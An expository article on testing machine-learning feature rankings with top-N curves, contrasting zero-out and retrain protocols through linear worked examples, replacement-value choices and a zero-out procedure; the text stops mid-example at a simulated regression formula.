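# Scoring a feature ranking by its top N features: the zero-out and retrain protocols

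## What a feature ranking is and how its top N features are tested

A feature ranking is a list of a machine-learning model's inputs, ordered from most to least important. Researchers use such rankings to understand what a model relies on and to decide which data are worth collecting. To test a ranking, they can keep only its top N features and measure how well a model still predicts. Two common ways to do this are to set the other features to zero in the network they have already trained (zero-out) or to train a new network on the top N features (retrain).

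A feature is one input variable. In *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg (2017) trained a neural network to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. They used public records from the PhysioNet 2012 Challenge, which cover 4,000 patients, of whom 554 died, with 37 measurements from each patient's first 48 hours in the unit. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its predictions fit the known outcomes of one group of patients. Test performance is how well the network predicts outcomes for other patients, not used in training.

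The simplest measure of test performance is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Accuracy can mislead here because predicting survival for every patient is right about 86% of the time. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network of Chang and colleagues reached 0.808. When the target is a number, such as a song's release year, a common measure is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and true values, so lower is better.

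For the mortality network, Chang and colleagues' method ranked the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside score of consciousness) first, urine output second and blood urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function) third. On the same data, a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, ranked urine output first, the coma scale second and heart rate third. Both lists look medically sensible, so deciding which is better requires a test.

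### Why a ranking is hard to check

Nobody knows the true order of the features for real patients, so we cannot test each list by comparing it with that order. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it.

There may also be no single true order. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, define the rank of feature j as the number of features i with |φᵢ| > |φⱼ|, where φ is a feature's importance, so the top feature has rank 0. The importances determine the ranks, but they depend on the model and the importance measure, and Chen and colleagues accept that each measure may define its own ground truth.

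The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Slavkov, Petković and colleagues (2020), in *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings*, give the example of a target that is on exactly when one of two binary features is on and the other is off. Neither feature alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it. A method that scores features one at a time would therefore score both as irrelevant.

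Simulated data remove the difficulty, because the researcher chooses the true order. A rank correlation is then enough. The usual one is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 (the exact reverse of the true order) to 1 (a perfect match). For n features without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's true rank and its estimated rank. With four features and the first two swapped, the sum is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Swapping the last two also gives 0.8. The coefficient puts no extra weight on the top of the list, which is the part most users care about.

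Chang and colleagues built a simulation of this kind with 40 random features. The target was a sum of the first 20, each included less often than the one before, from 100% of the time for the first to 5% for the twentieth. The other 20 were noise. Their method's coefficient over all 40 features was 0.933, close to the maximum of about 0.94. The maximum is below 1 because a ranking has to put the noise features in some order, although their true ranks are tied.

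The LASSO, a linear method that shrinks unhelpful weights to zero, scored 0.997 on the 20 informative features but only 0.10 on all 40. It could order the informative features by strength but could not separate them from noise. In a second simulation, where the target depended on products of pairs of features, the LASSO's score on all 40 fell to −0.07, compared with 0.909 for Chang and colleagues' method.

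### The top-N curve and the two protocols

The true order of the features is unknown for real data, so researchers measure test performance instead. They keep only the top feature and record test performance, then keep the top two, and so on down the list. The top-N curve plots test performance against N. Slavkov and colleagues explain that a better ranking should have a higher curve because, at any given N, its top N contains more of the features that are relevant to the target. A good ranking therefore reaches high performance with few features. All curves meet at the right-hand end, apart from chance variation in training, because every ranking keeps all the features at that point.

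Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) published an early pair of such curves in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*. Their data recorded the activity of 7,129 genes in patients with one of two types of leukemia. For each number of top-ranked genes, they trained a linear classifier on 38 samples. One ranking came from their own method, and the other scored each gene separately by how much its average activity differed between the two types. The table gives the share of 34 test samples that the classifier got right.

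| Genes kept | Guyon and colleagues' ranking | One-gene-at-a-time ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 7,129 (all) | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The first ranking has the higher curve over most of the range, though the curves cross at 64 genes. The gaps are small. One sample accounts for 0.03, so the curves differ by three samples at eight genes. Both classifiers did worse with all the genes than with eight, because a model trained on thousands of features and a few dozen samples easily fits chance patterns in the training data. *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) rightly states only that performance "presumably" goes up when the selected features are more informative.

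A single curve also needs a baseline for comparison, usually a random ranking. Slavkov and colleagues treat a random ranking as the worst case because it contains no information about which features are relevant. They estimate its expected curve by averaging over randomly drawn feature sets.

Guyon and colleagues trained a fresh classifier for every row of the table. That is one of two options, and Chang and colleagues named both:

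- **Zero-out.** Keep the top N features, set the rest to zero, and test the network that is already trained. In the mortality example with N = 5, the network would receive five real measurements per patient and zeros for the other 32. Chang and colleagues use this to judge "how well we interpret a given classifier".
- **Retrain.** Train a new network of the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers and units) on the top N features, then test it. For Chang and colleagues this indicates "which features are important under this neural network architecture".

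Zero-out keeps the network's weights fixed, so a feature counts if this particular network uses it. Because retrain lets the weights change, a feature counts under that protocol if a network of this kind can learn from it.

### Global rankings, per-input rankings and the order of removal

The mortality rankings are global, meaning that the features have the same order for every patient in the dataset. A per-input ranking orders the features separately for each input. Per-input rankings are common for images, where the features are pixels and the pixel in the top left corner has no fixed meaning. They come from attribution methods, which score each feature of an input by its importance to the model's output.

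Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, illustrate the difference with bicycles. On average, wheels and handlebars may distinguish pictures of bicycles from other pictures. That average explanation fails for a picture in which something hides the wheels, even if the network still recognizes the bicycle, perhaps from other parts of the frame or from a cyclist. Conversely, Chang and colleagues note that methods explaining one decision at a time are awkward for producing a single ranking for the whole dataset.

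Medical researchers also use per-input rankings. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* describes a test on 70 chest X-rays in which the researchers set pixels or larger segments of each image to zero, starting with those the explanation method scored as most relevant.

With a global ranking, the same features are discarded from every example, so the retrained network can have fewer inputs. With a per-input ranking, the discarded pixels differ from image to image, so the retrained network keeps its full input size and each image has its own mask, which records which of its features are missing.

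The X-ray test also ran in the opposite direction from a top-N curve. In keep order, the researcher keeps only the top-ranked features, and performance stays high if the ranking is good. In remove order, the researcher removes those features instead, and a good ranking makes performance fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues named the retrained versions KAR (Keep And Retrain) and ROAR (Remove And Retrain). Slavkov and colleagues draw both curves for global rankings. For the second curve, they train models on only the bottom-ranked features, so poor performance suggests a good ranking.

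The two orders can give different results for the same feature. The PhysioNet records contain systolic blood pressure from two sources, an invasive line and an external cuff. In keep order, either reading may be enough. In remove order, deleting one may barely reduce a retrained model's performance, because the other carries much of the same information, an overlap called redundancy.

### What people do with a ranking

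A feature ranking can be used to audit a model. Guyon and colleagues trained classifiers on 31 samples from a second dataset, of normal and cancerous colon tissue, and two different ranking methods both put a smooth-muscle gene first. Normal samples contain a lot of muscle, while tumors are mostly epithelial cells, so the classifiers were separating the samples by tissue composition, which doesn't help identify cancer genes. When the researchers trained on all 62 samples, the highest-ranked muscle gene dropped to 41st in their own ranking, but only to fifth in the ranking that scored genes one at a time.

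An audit like this depends on the ranking faithfully describing the model being audited. If it doesn't, the muscle gene could be a false alarm, or a real problem could go unnoticed further down the list. Zero-out fits this purpose more closely than retraining because the audit is of a model that already exists.

The other use is deciding which measurements to pay for. Chang and colleagues had in mind a diagnostic procedure that needs as few clinical tests as possible, to save money and spare patients. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem in genetics, where studies often identify hundreds of variants linked to a disease but laboratories can usually afford to validate a few dozen at most. A hospital that drops half its tests would presumably train a new model on the rest, as the retrain protocol does.

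### Earlier roots

Both protocols grew out of methods for making models smaller. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined the relevance of a network unit, which could be an input, as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. In one demonstration, input A fully determined the output, while inputs B and C only correlated with it, at 0.6 and 0.2. The network's connection weights mirrored those correlations, but the relevance scores were 5.36 for A and close to zero for the other inputs. Mozer and Smolensky then removed the least relevant unit, retrained the network and repeated the process.

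In *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, from the early 1990s, Moody and Utans studied a network that predicted the credit ratings of 196 firms from ten financial ratios. They replaced each input with its average, ranked the inputs by how much the error rose, and deleted them, starting with the least important. Their estimate of the error on new firms was lowest with eight inputs left.

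Guyon and colleagues gave the procedure the name it still has, recursive feature elimination. It trains the classifier, scores the features, drops the lowest-scoring one, and repeats. They retrained at every round because a score for the effect of removing one feature is poor at predicting the effect of removing many. This retraining helps produce the ranking, whereas the retrain protocol trains new models only to test a ranking that is already complete.

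Tests that remove pixels instead left the network unchanged. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, flipped pixels in images of handwritten digits. The network's prediction for the correct digit declined much faster when they started with the highest-scoring pixels than when they started with pixels that scored near zero. Samek and colleagues extended the test to color photographs. They filled small squares with random values, starting with the most relevant squares, and compared the results with those from filling squares in random order.

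Chang and colleagues ran both protocols on the same global rankings in 2017. A year later, Hooker and colleagues applied retraining to pixel removal. They argued that altered images differ from the ones the network was trained on (distribution shift), and that without retraining, nobody can tell whether performance fell because of this shift or because the missing pixels mattered.

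## What each protocol measures, with an example where they disagree

Zero-out and retrain can disagree about which features to keep, even when the model is linear. The disagreement comes from redundant features, because only a retrained model can use one feature to make up for the loss of another. With a linear model, we can calculate the size of this effect exactly and avoid the separate problem that non-linear networks give unreliable outputs on inputs unlike their training data.

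### The two scores as formulas

Let S be the set of kept features (the top N of a ranking) and R the set of removed ones. Each example has a target y and feature values x_S and x_R. Let f be the network trained on all the features, and let ℓ be the loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions such as the squared error. Then

Zero-out(S) = E[ℓ(y, f(x_S, 0))]

Retrain(S) = min_g E[ℓ(y, g(x_S))]

where E is the average over test examples, and g ranges over all networks of the same architecture that take only the kept features as input. Lower is better for both. The retrain formula describes an ideal, in which training data are unlimited and training always finds the best weights. A real retrained network only approximates it.

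The trained network f appears only in the first formula. Two networks that predict equally well but use the features differently can therefore have different zero-out curves for the same ranking, though their ideal retrain curve is the same.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, make a similar distinction between "model-based" and "universal" predictive power. Universal power allows g to be any function, whereas the retrain protocol ties g to an architecture. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that a feature can carry real information that the chosen class of models cannot represent. In Slavkov and colleagues' example of two binary features that determine the target only in combination, a linear model retrained on both does no better than a constant guess.

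### Both scores for a linear model

Now let f be a linear regression fitted by least squares, so its coefficients β minimize the average squared error. Assume also that the features are centred to have a mean of zero, as Chang and colleagues did with their continuous inputs. Setting a feature to zero then gives every patient the average value of that feature.

The full model predicts β_S'x_S + β_R'x_R, where β_R'x_R means each removed feature times its coefficient, added up. Zeroing the removed features deletes that second part. The new error is the full model's error plus the deleted part. Least squares leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every feature, so the two variances simply add:

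Zero-out(S) = L₀ + β_R' Σ_RR β_R

Here L₀ is the full model's mean squared error and Σ_RR is the covariance matrix of the removed features, a table of how much each one varies and how they vary together. The added term is the variance of the removed features' contribution to the prediction.

A retrained model can do better if the kept features help to predict the removed ones. The best linear estimate of x_R from x_S is Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ x_S, where Σ_SS holds the covariances among the kept features and Σ_RS those between removed and kept. Retraining builds this estimate into the new coefficients, and only the part of x_R that the kept features cannot predict still costs anything:

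Retrain(S) = L₀ + β_R' (Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR) β_R

Subtracting the second score from the first gives the gap between the protocols:

Gap(S) = β_R' Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR β_R

This is the variance of the portion of the deleted part of the prediction that the kept features can recover. It is never negative, and it is zero when the kept and removed features are uncorrelated.

In *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022), Gao, Stevens and colleagues derive both formulas for the removal of a single feature. They conclude that the fixed-model score "can significantly overestimate variable importance" when features are correlated. That criticism assumes their goal of learning how much a variable affects the response. They accept that the fixed-model score is better for learning how much a variable affects the model.

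The same contrast appears in ordinary regression output, which lists a coefficient and a t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) for each feature. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) shows that, for features on the same scale, fixed-model scores follow the coefficients and retrained scores follow the t-statistics. A feature that largely duplicates another can have a large coefficient and a small t-statistic. Bladen and colleagues decline to say which score is better.

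### Three features and two answers

Suppose y = x1 + x2 + 0.8·x3 with no noise. Each feature has variance 1, x1 and x2 have correlation 0.9, and x3 is independent of both. The full model makes no errors, so L₀ is zero. The table gives the mean squared error for each set of kept features.

| Features kept | Zero-out | Retrain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.44 | 4.44 | 0 |
| x1 (or x2) | 1.64 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
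| x3 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 (or x2 and x3) | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under zero-out, the best pair is x1 and x2, because dropping x3 increases the error by 0.8² = 0.64, whereas dropping x2 increases it by 1. Under retrain, the best pair is x1 and x3, because x1 predicts most of x2. The part of x2 that x1 cannot predict has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so dropping x2 increases the retrained model's error by only that amount.

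The ranking x1, x2, x3 has the better zero-out curve, and the ranking x1, x3, x2 has the better retrain curve. Both results are correct. The fixed model loses more without x2 than without x3, and someone building a new model from two measurements should choose x1 and x3.

The last rows of the table also show the effect of removing one feature at a time. In the fixed model, removing x1, x2 or x3 worsens the score by 1, 1 and 0.64, respectively. With retraining, the changes are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.64, so x3 moves from last place to first. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression*, a 2026 study of methods that search for formulas to fit data, describes the same pattern. Two noisy copies of a strong signal scored lower after refitting than a weaker, independent feature. The study treats this as a failure because its algorithm uses the scores to decide which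 features to protect and might discard both copies.

Removing x1 and x2 together raises the error by 3.80 under either protocol, ten times the sum of the increases when each is removed alone and the model is retrained. A ranking based on those separate increases would put x3 first and have a retrain error of 3.80 at N = 1, compared with 0.83 for a ranking that starts with x1. A top-N curve reveals this problem because each point is measured with all the features below the cutoff removed at once.

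### Where the lost coefficient goes

The retrained model makes up for x2 by giving x1 more weight. The best estimate of x2 from the other features is 0.9·x1. Putting that in place of x2 gives

y ≈ x1 + 0.9·x1 + 0.8·x3 = 1.9·x1 + 0.8·x3

and the coefficient of x1 rises from 1 to 1.9, while that of x3 stays where it was.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the general rule for least squares when the features depend on one another linearly. Suppose that the best prediction of feature j gives feature k a weight of γ_k. After refitting without feature j, the coefficient of feature k changes from β_k to β_k + γ_k β_j. The total squared error on the training data rises by

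β_j² Σᵢ δᵢⱼ²

apart from a term that is negligible in large samples. Here δᵢⱼ is the part of feature j that the other features fail to predict for example i. In the example, β_j is 1 and the average of δ² is 0.19, which matches the table.

A companion theorem covers the fixed model. When Hooker and Mentch shuffle feature j among the examples, the expected rise in error is 2β_j² Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)², where x̄ⱼ is the feature's mean. This formula no longer includes the correlations between features. The factor of 2 arises because shuffling removes the right value and also inserts a wrong one, which adds its own variance. Setting the feature to its mean raises the error by half as much.

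Hooker and Mentch also found this kind of disagreement in real data, when they used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values in the trained forest, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on shuffled values. Part of that difference may come from how forests behave on unfamiliar combinations of inputs, so the linear formulas may not explain all of it.

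We can get the retrain score without retraining. If we leave the original model alone but feed it 0.9·x1 wherever it expects x2, its output is again 1.9·x1 + 0.8·x3. Covert and colleagues prove a general version for ideal models under squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They show that averaging the full model's output over the plausible values of the missing features, given the kept ones, yields the best possible model on the kept features. Zero-out ignores the kept features when it fills in the missing ones, which causes the gap in the linear case. Replacing retraining with this averaging requires knowing how the features depend on one another.

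### A copy that the model ignores

The two protocols' scores differ most when one feature is an exact copy of another and the model uses only the original. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses a model f(x1, x2) = x1 with two binary features that are always equal. Suppose the target is also x1 and we keep only x2. With x1 fixed at its average, the model outputs ½ for every example, so zero-out gives x2 no credit. A model retrained on x2 predicts perfectly, so retrain gives x2 full credit.

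*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) notes that a random forest may share the importance between two duplicate features, while the LASSO may give all of it to one. The zero-out score then depends on an arbitrary choice made during training. Suppose the target equals a feature with a variance of 1, and the data contain two copies of that feature. A model could put weights of 1 and 0 on the copies, or ½ and ½, or 0 and 1. All three models make identical predictions on real data, but if we keep only the second copy, their zero-out errors are 1, 0.25 and 0. The ideal retrain error is 0 in every case.

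Even the best possible model can ignore a correlated feature. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the target is the product of two independent features, Z and W, plus noise. A third feature, Q, has a correlation of ρ with Z. The best model predicts Z times W and ignores Q. If we keep only W and Q, zeroing Z makes this model output zero for every example. A model retrained on W and Q can instead predict ρ·Q·W, which, with ρ = 0.9, recovers 81% of the variance that the full model explains.

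Janzing and colleagues argue that a feature the model ignores, such as Q or an exact copy, should get no credit because changing it can never change the output. This is a sound argument about the model, but it has no bearing on whether a hospital could replace an expensive test with a cheaper one that gives the same information.

A feature can be called irrelevant if the function f does not depend on it, or if it adds no information about the target once the other features are known. Raskutti and colleagues work out when these two definitions agree. Under some technical conditions, they agree if the target is an exact function of the features and no feature is fully determined by the others. Exact copies violate the second requirement. The three-feature example meets both requirements if, say, the features are normally distributed, and no feature is irrelevant under either definition. The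 two definitions still order the features differently, so agreeing on which features are irrelevant does not guarantee the same ranking.

### Why ideal retraining never does worse

In the table, the retrain error is never higher than the zero-out error. This also holds for neural networks if training is ideal. Once the removed inputs are fixed at zero, f depends only on the kept features. A new network of the same architecture, with f's weights but without the connections from the removed inputs, would produce exactly the same output. The minimum in the retrain formula is taken over a set that includes this network, so it cannot be higher than this network's loss, which is the zero-out error.

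A function of all the features can ignore some of them, so the best achievable loss cannot rise when a feature becomes available. An ideal retrain curve therefore cannot get worse as N grows. Raskutti and colleagues use a similar argument to compare models with and without a feature.

Zero-out curves have no such guarantee. If the correlation between x1 and x2 in the example is −0.9 instead of 0.9, the two features largely cancel, and predicting the average for everyone gives an error of only 0.84. Keeping x1 alone raises the zero-out error to 1.64, because the fixed model still gives x1 a coefficient of 1 without x2 to offset it. Retraining lowers the coefficient to 0.1 and gives an error of 0.83. A dip in performance along a zero-out curve therefore doesn't prove that the feature added there is uninformative.

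The guarantee for retraining applies only to the loss that training minimizes. A network with lower cross-entropy can also have lower accuracy or AUROC, so curves drawn with those measures can cross even under ideal training.

Real training brings further exceptions, and one cause is limited data. Suppose that the features in the original example are normally distributed and that we have 20 training examples. The full model still recovers the exact coefficients because the data contain no noise, and keeping x1 and x2 gives a zero-out error of 0.64. When a model is retrained on x1 and x2, the contribution of x3 acts as noise and makes the coefficients slightly inaccurate. If the retrained model has no intercept, its expected error is 0.64 × (1 + 2/17), or about 0.72. With 1,000 examples, the expected error is 0.641, so the disadvantage of retraining almost disappears.

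*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) describes the problem in general terms for scores that refit a model without one feature. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds the best achievable. Apart from sampling noise, the error in such a score is the refitted model's excess loss minus the full model's. The score is therefore right when the two are equal, and it overstates the feature's importance when the refitted model's excess loss is larger.

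A retrained network can easily fail to learn all it could from the kept features when researchers tune a model's settings on the full feature set and then reuse them. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reused settings this way to avoid a separate search for every subset, and they warn that settings suited to the full model may not suit a restricted one. Anyone running both protocols can check for this problem by comparing the losses. If the retrained network's loss is clearly higher than the zeroed network's, retraining has fallen short and the retrain curve understates the value of the kept features.

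### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice underlying these protocols, which is how to handle features whose values are not known. The choice arises in computing Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is added to the set of known features, taken over every possible order of adding them.

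The interventional version draws the unknown features independently of the known ones. For a linear model, feature i then gets β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is its coefficient and μ_i is its mean. This equals the change in output when we set the feature to its mean, as zero-out does with centred data. The observational version draws the unknown features conditional on the known ones, so, as with retraining, a feature can get credit for information it carries about others.

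Chen, Janizek and colleagues first consider a bank that rejects a loan application. The applicant wants to know what to change, and the answer depends only on the bank's actual model. The researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them, in ranked order, with their mean values, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more.

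This result was almost inevitable, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, so the interventional value is exactly the drop that the test measures. The experiment illustrates which rankings score well on a fixed-model test more than it provides independent evidence for one kind of Shapley value.

The second case is a search for genes that determine how patients respond to a cancer drug, where the model matters only as a way to find those genes. The researchers took real gene-activity measurements (RNA sequencing) from patients with acute myeloid leukemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They trained a LASSO and ranked the genes by their average Shapley values. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes at each position in the list than the interventional one, and both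 did better than a random ranking.

The LASSO tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, much like the model that ignored the copy. When it was replaced with an elastic net, a related method that spreads weight across correlated features, the interventional ranking also recovered more of the true genes. How faithful a ranking is to the data therefore depends partly on the model it explains. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the observational values took six hours on a laptop.

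### Which question calls for which protocol

Zero-out suits questions about a model that will stay as it is, such as those from the rejected applicant or an auditor. It can also reproduce a real event, such as a laboratory feed failing and a hospital's software filling in average values. The model's loss will then be the zero-out loss.

An auditor can misread a low score. Covert and colleagues note that a fixed-model method can give a sensitive attribute such as race a score of zero even if the model depends on a correlated feature such as zip code. The score correctly shows that the model does not use the race column, but it doesn't show that the predictions are unrelated to race. Chen, Janizek and colleagues demonstrate the alternative, the observational version, with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass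 index was not an input, but it received credit because it is correlated with features that were. They suggest using this version to look for hidden reliance on an attribute that the modeler deliberately left out.

The retrain protocol suits decisions about what to measure when a new model will be trained afterward. A clinic that can afford two of the three measurements in the example should pick x1 and x3, a choice that only the retrain column supports. If the clinic already has all the other measurements and is deciding whether to add one more, it should look at how much that one improves a retrained model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend this kind of score for decisions about acquiring data. For finding a cheap substitute for a full set of measurements, they recommend looking at how well each feature predicts on its own.

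Neither protocol fits the gene search perfectly. Retraining suits it better because the search is a question about the data, but the biologist wants every gene that affects the response, including genes that carry overlapping information. The second gene in a correlated pair adds little to a retrain curve, just as x2 adds little once x1 is in the set. A ranking that lists both genes near the top could therefore serve the biologist well and still have a worse retrain curve than a ranking that lists only one of them there.

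## How to run the zero-out protocol

Zero-out needs a trained network, a ranking of its features and test data not used in training. The steps below use cross-validation, which divides the data into equal parts (folds) and tests on each in turn.

1. Set one fold aside for testing. Calculate each feature's mean and standard deviation on the other folds, then standardise all the data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
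2. Train the network once, on all the features, and leave its weights alone from then on.
3. Rank the features using only the training data.
4. Choose the values of N. Include 0 and the total number of features, and space the values closely at the low end, where curves usually change fastest.
5. For each N, copy the test data and replace every value outside the top N with zero.
6. Run the copy through the network and record the test performance.
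7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for each competing ranking and for several random rankings.
8. Start again from step 1 with the next fold. At the end, plot each ranking's average curve and its spread across folds.

Chang and colleagues used five folds, held back a tenth of the training data for validation, and clipped outliers before standardising. Every curve has to end at the network's ordinary test performance, so a mismatch there suggests a bug.

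Step 3 excludes the test data because some useless features will match the test outcomes by chance. A ranking based on those outcomes would put such features too high, which would make its curve look better than it should. A per-input ranking has to use the test example itself, but it should explain the class the network predicts. If it explains the true class, the label influences which features stay.

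The protocol takes little compute because after training it needs only forward passes, in which the network turns one input into one prediction. The number of passes is the number of test examples times the number of values of N times the number of rankings, so adding a ranking requires more passes but no more training. Support2, one of Chang and colleagues' datasets, covers 9,105 hospital patients. Each patient is in the test set of one of the five folds, so ten values of N and nine rankings take about 820,000 passes, or 164,000 per fold. This is equivalent to roughly 25 sweeps through the fold's training data, while Chang and colleagues allowed up to 600 sweeps for training the network.

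### When zero is a poor stand-in

The main choice is the replacement value. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) removed random patches from photographs and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence in its original answer. Changing the replacement value typically moved that area by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the patches.

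In raw data, zero is a value like any other, and a heart rate of 0 describes a dead patient. After standardisation, zeroing a continuous feature replaces it with its mean, but Chang and colleagues used one-hot encoding for categories. This gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others, so a patient with the second of four diagnoses becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. Zeroing all four columns produces a patient with no diagnosis, who may match nobody in the training data. Some analysts drop one category's column to save space. All zeros then means the dropped category, so zero-out gives every patient that diagnosis. It is safer to rank and remove a variable's columns together, and to fill them with the diagnosis of a randomly chosen patient.

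Markers for missing values need similar care. In the PhysioNet data, Chang and colleagues filled unmeasured hours with 0 and gave each measurement a second column, set to 1 when the value was missing. Zeros are common in the measurement column of the training data, but a missing value always comes with a 1 in the marker column. Zeroing both columns would therefore describe a patient whose reading was measured every hour and was always exactly average.

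Zero usually means black in images. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) notes that blacking out pixels may have no effect on an image whose background is already black.

### Mean, random draw or estimate

The alternative to replacing removed features with a fixed value is to draw their values at random. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) distinguishes marginal draws, which don't depend on the kept features, from conditional draws, which do. Interventional Shapley values use marginal draws, and observational Shapley values use conditional ones. A marginal draw can copy all the removed features' values from one random training example, which preserves the relationships among them.

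In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) compared eight explanation methods, using several replacement values side by side, on models that predict whether chronic kidney disease will progress to kidney failure. Their Keep Absolute metric is zero-out with a per-input ranking. It orders each patient's features by the absolute size of their scores, keeps the top fraction and measures the model's accuracy. They used eleven fractions, 100 test samples and ten models trained on different splits of the data, and summarized each accuracy curve by the area under it.

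The metric has three versions. The mask version replaces removed features with their means. The resample version replaces them with values from a random training example, repeats this 100 times and averages the model's outputs. The impute version estimates their values from the kept features, using the correlations in the data. If each of the ten models runs on 100 samples, the mask version takes 11,000 predictions per explanation method and the resample version takes 1.1 million.

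Each version approximates the model's average output over the plausible values of the missing features, given the kept ones. The table shows when each approximation is exact. It also gives the mean squared errors for the earlier three-feature example, where x1 and x2 are strongly correlated.

| Replacement | Exact if | Keep x1 and x2 | Keep x1 and x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (mask) | the model is linear and the features are independent | 0.64 | 1.00 |
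| Random draws, outputs averaged (resample) | the features are independent | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Estimate from kept features (impute) | the model is linear and the estimates are right | 0.64 | 0.19 |

The first two versions favour the same pair as zero-out, x1 and x2. Imputation replaces x2 with the estimate 0.9·x1, so it gives the same scores as retraining and favours x1 and x3. Lundberg and colleagues warn that imputation avoids unrealistic inputs but has the drawback of "encouraging explanation methods to assign importance to correlated features". In the extreme case, where the model ignores an exact copy of a feature it uses, imputation restores the original from the copy and so gives the copy full credit for the prediction. Imputation alone is therefore not a reliable way to find out what a particular model uses.

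The mean and the random draws give the same errors in the table only because the model is linear. Suppose the target is x², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts it perfectly. Measurements that are dangerous when either high or low behave a little like this. With x set to its mean, the model predicts 0 for everyone and the mean squared error is 3. Averaging the outputs over many random draws gives a prediction of 1, the target's true average, and an error of 2. Scoring each draw separately and then averaging the errors gives 4, because each draw inserts a wrong value. A report that uses random draws should therefore state whether it averaged the outputs or the errors.

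Mean replacement also favours rankings that come from the same operation. One method in Chang and colleagues' comparison sets each feature to its mean and ranks features by the rise in training loss. Their own method multiplies the trained network's inputs by random zeros and ones, and learns which features it can drop most often without raising the loss much, which is close to what zero-out measures. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) defends using the same replacement value in the ranking and the test, because most attribution scores depend on a baseline value that represents a missing feature, and a test with a different value can be biased against them. But a win under a matching value is weaker evidence that the ranking would do well under another.

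Conditional draws are the hardest to produce because they require a model of how the features depend on one another. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) offers several ways to generate them, including a Gaussian model and two tree-based ones. For a top-N curve, the draws must depend only on the kept features, since using the removed ones would let their information back in. This rules out the package's knockoff method, which creates synthetic copies of features and works only when the draw depends on all the other features. In images, removed pixels can be estimated more simply from neighbouring pixels.

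When a decision tree splits on a removed feature, one shortcut is Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm, which follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training examples that took it. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes this as a rough approximation to a conditional draw.

### Inputs unlike the training data

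Means and marginal draws can combine values that never occur together, such as normal hematocrit (the share of red cells in blood) in a patient with anemia. The network's output for such an input depends on how it extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch showed how much this can distort a ranking by simulating a target whose true formula they knew:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

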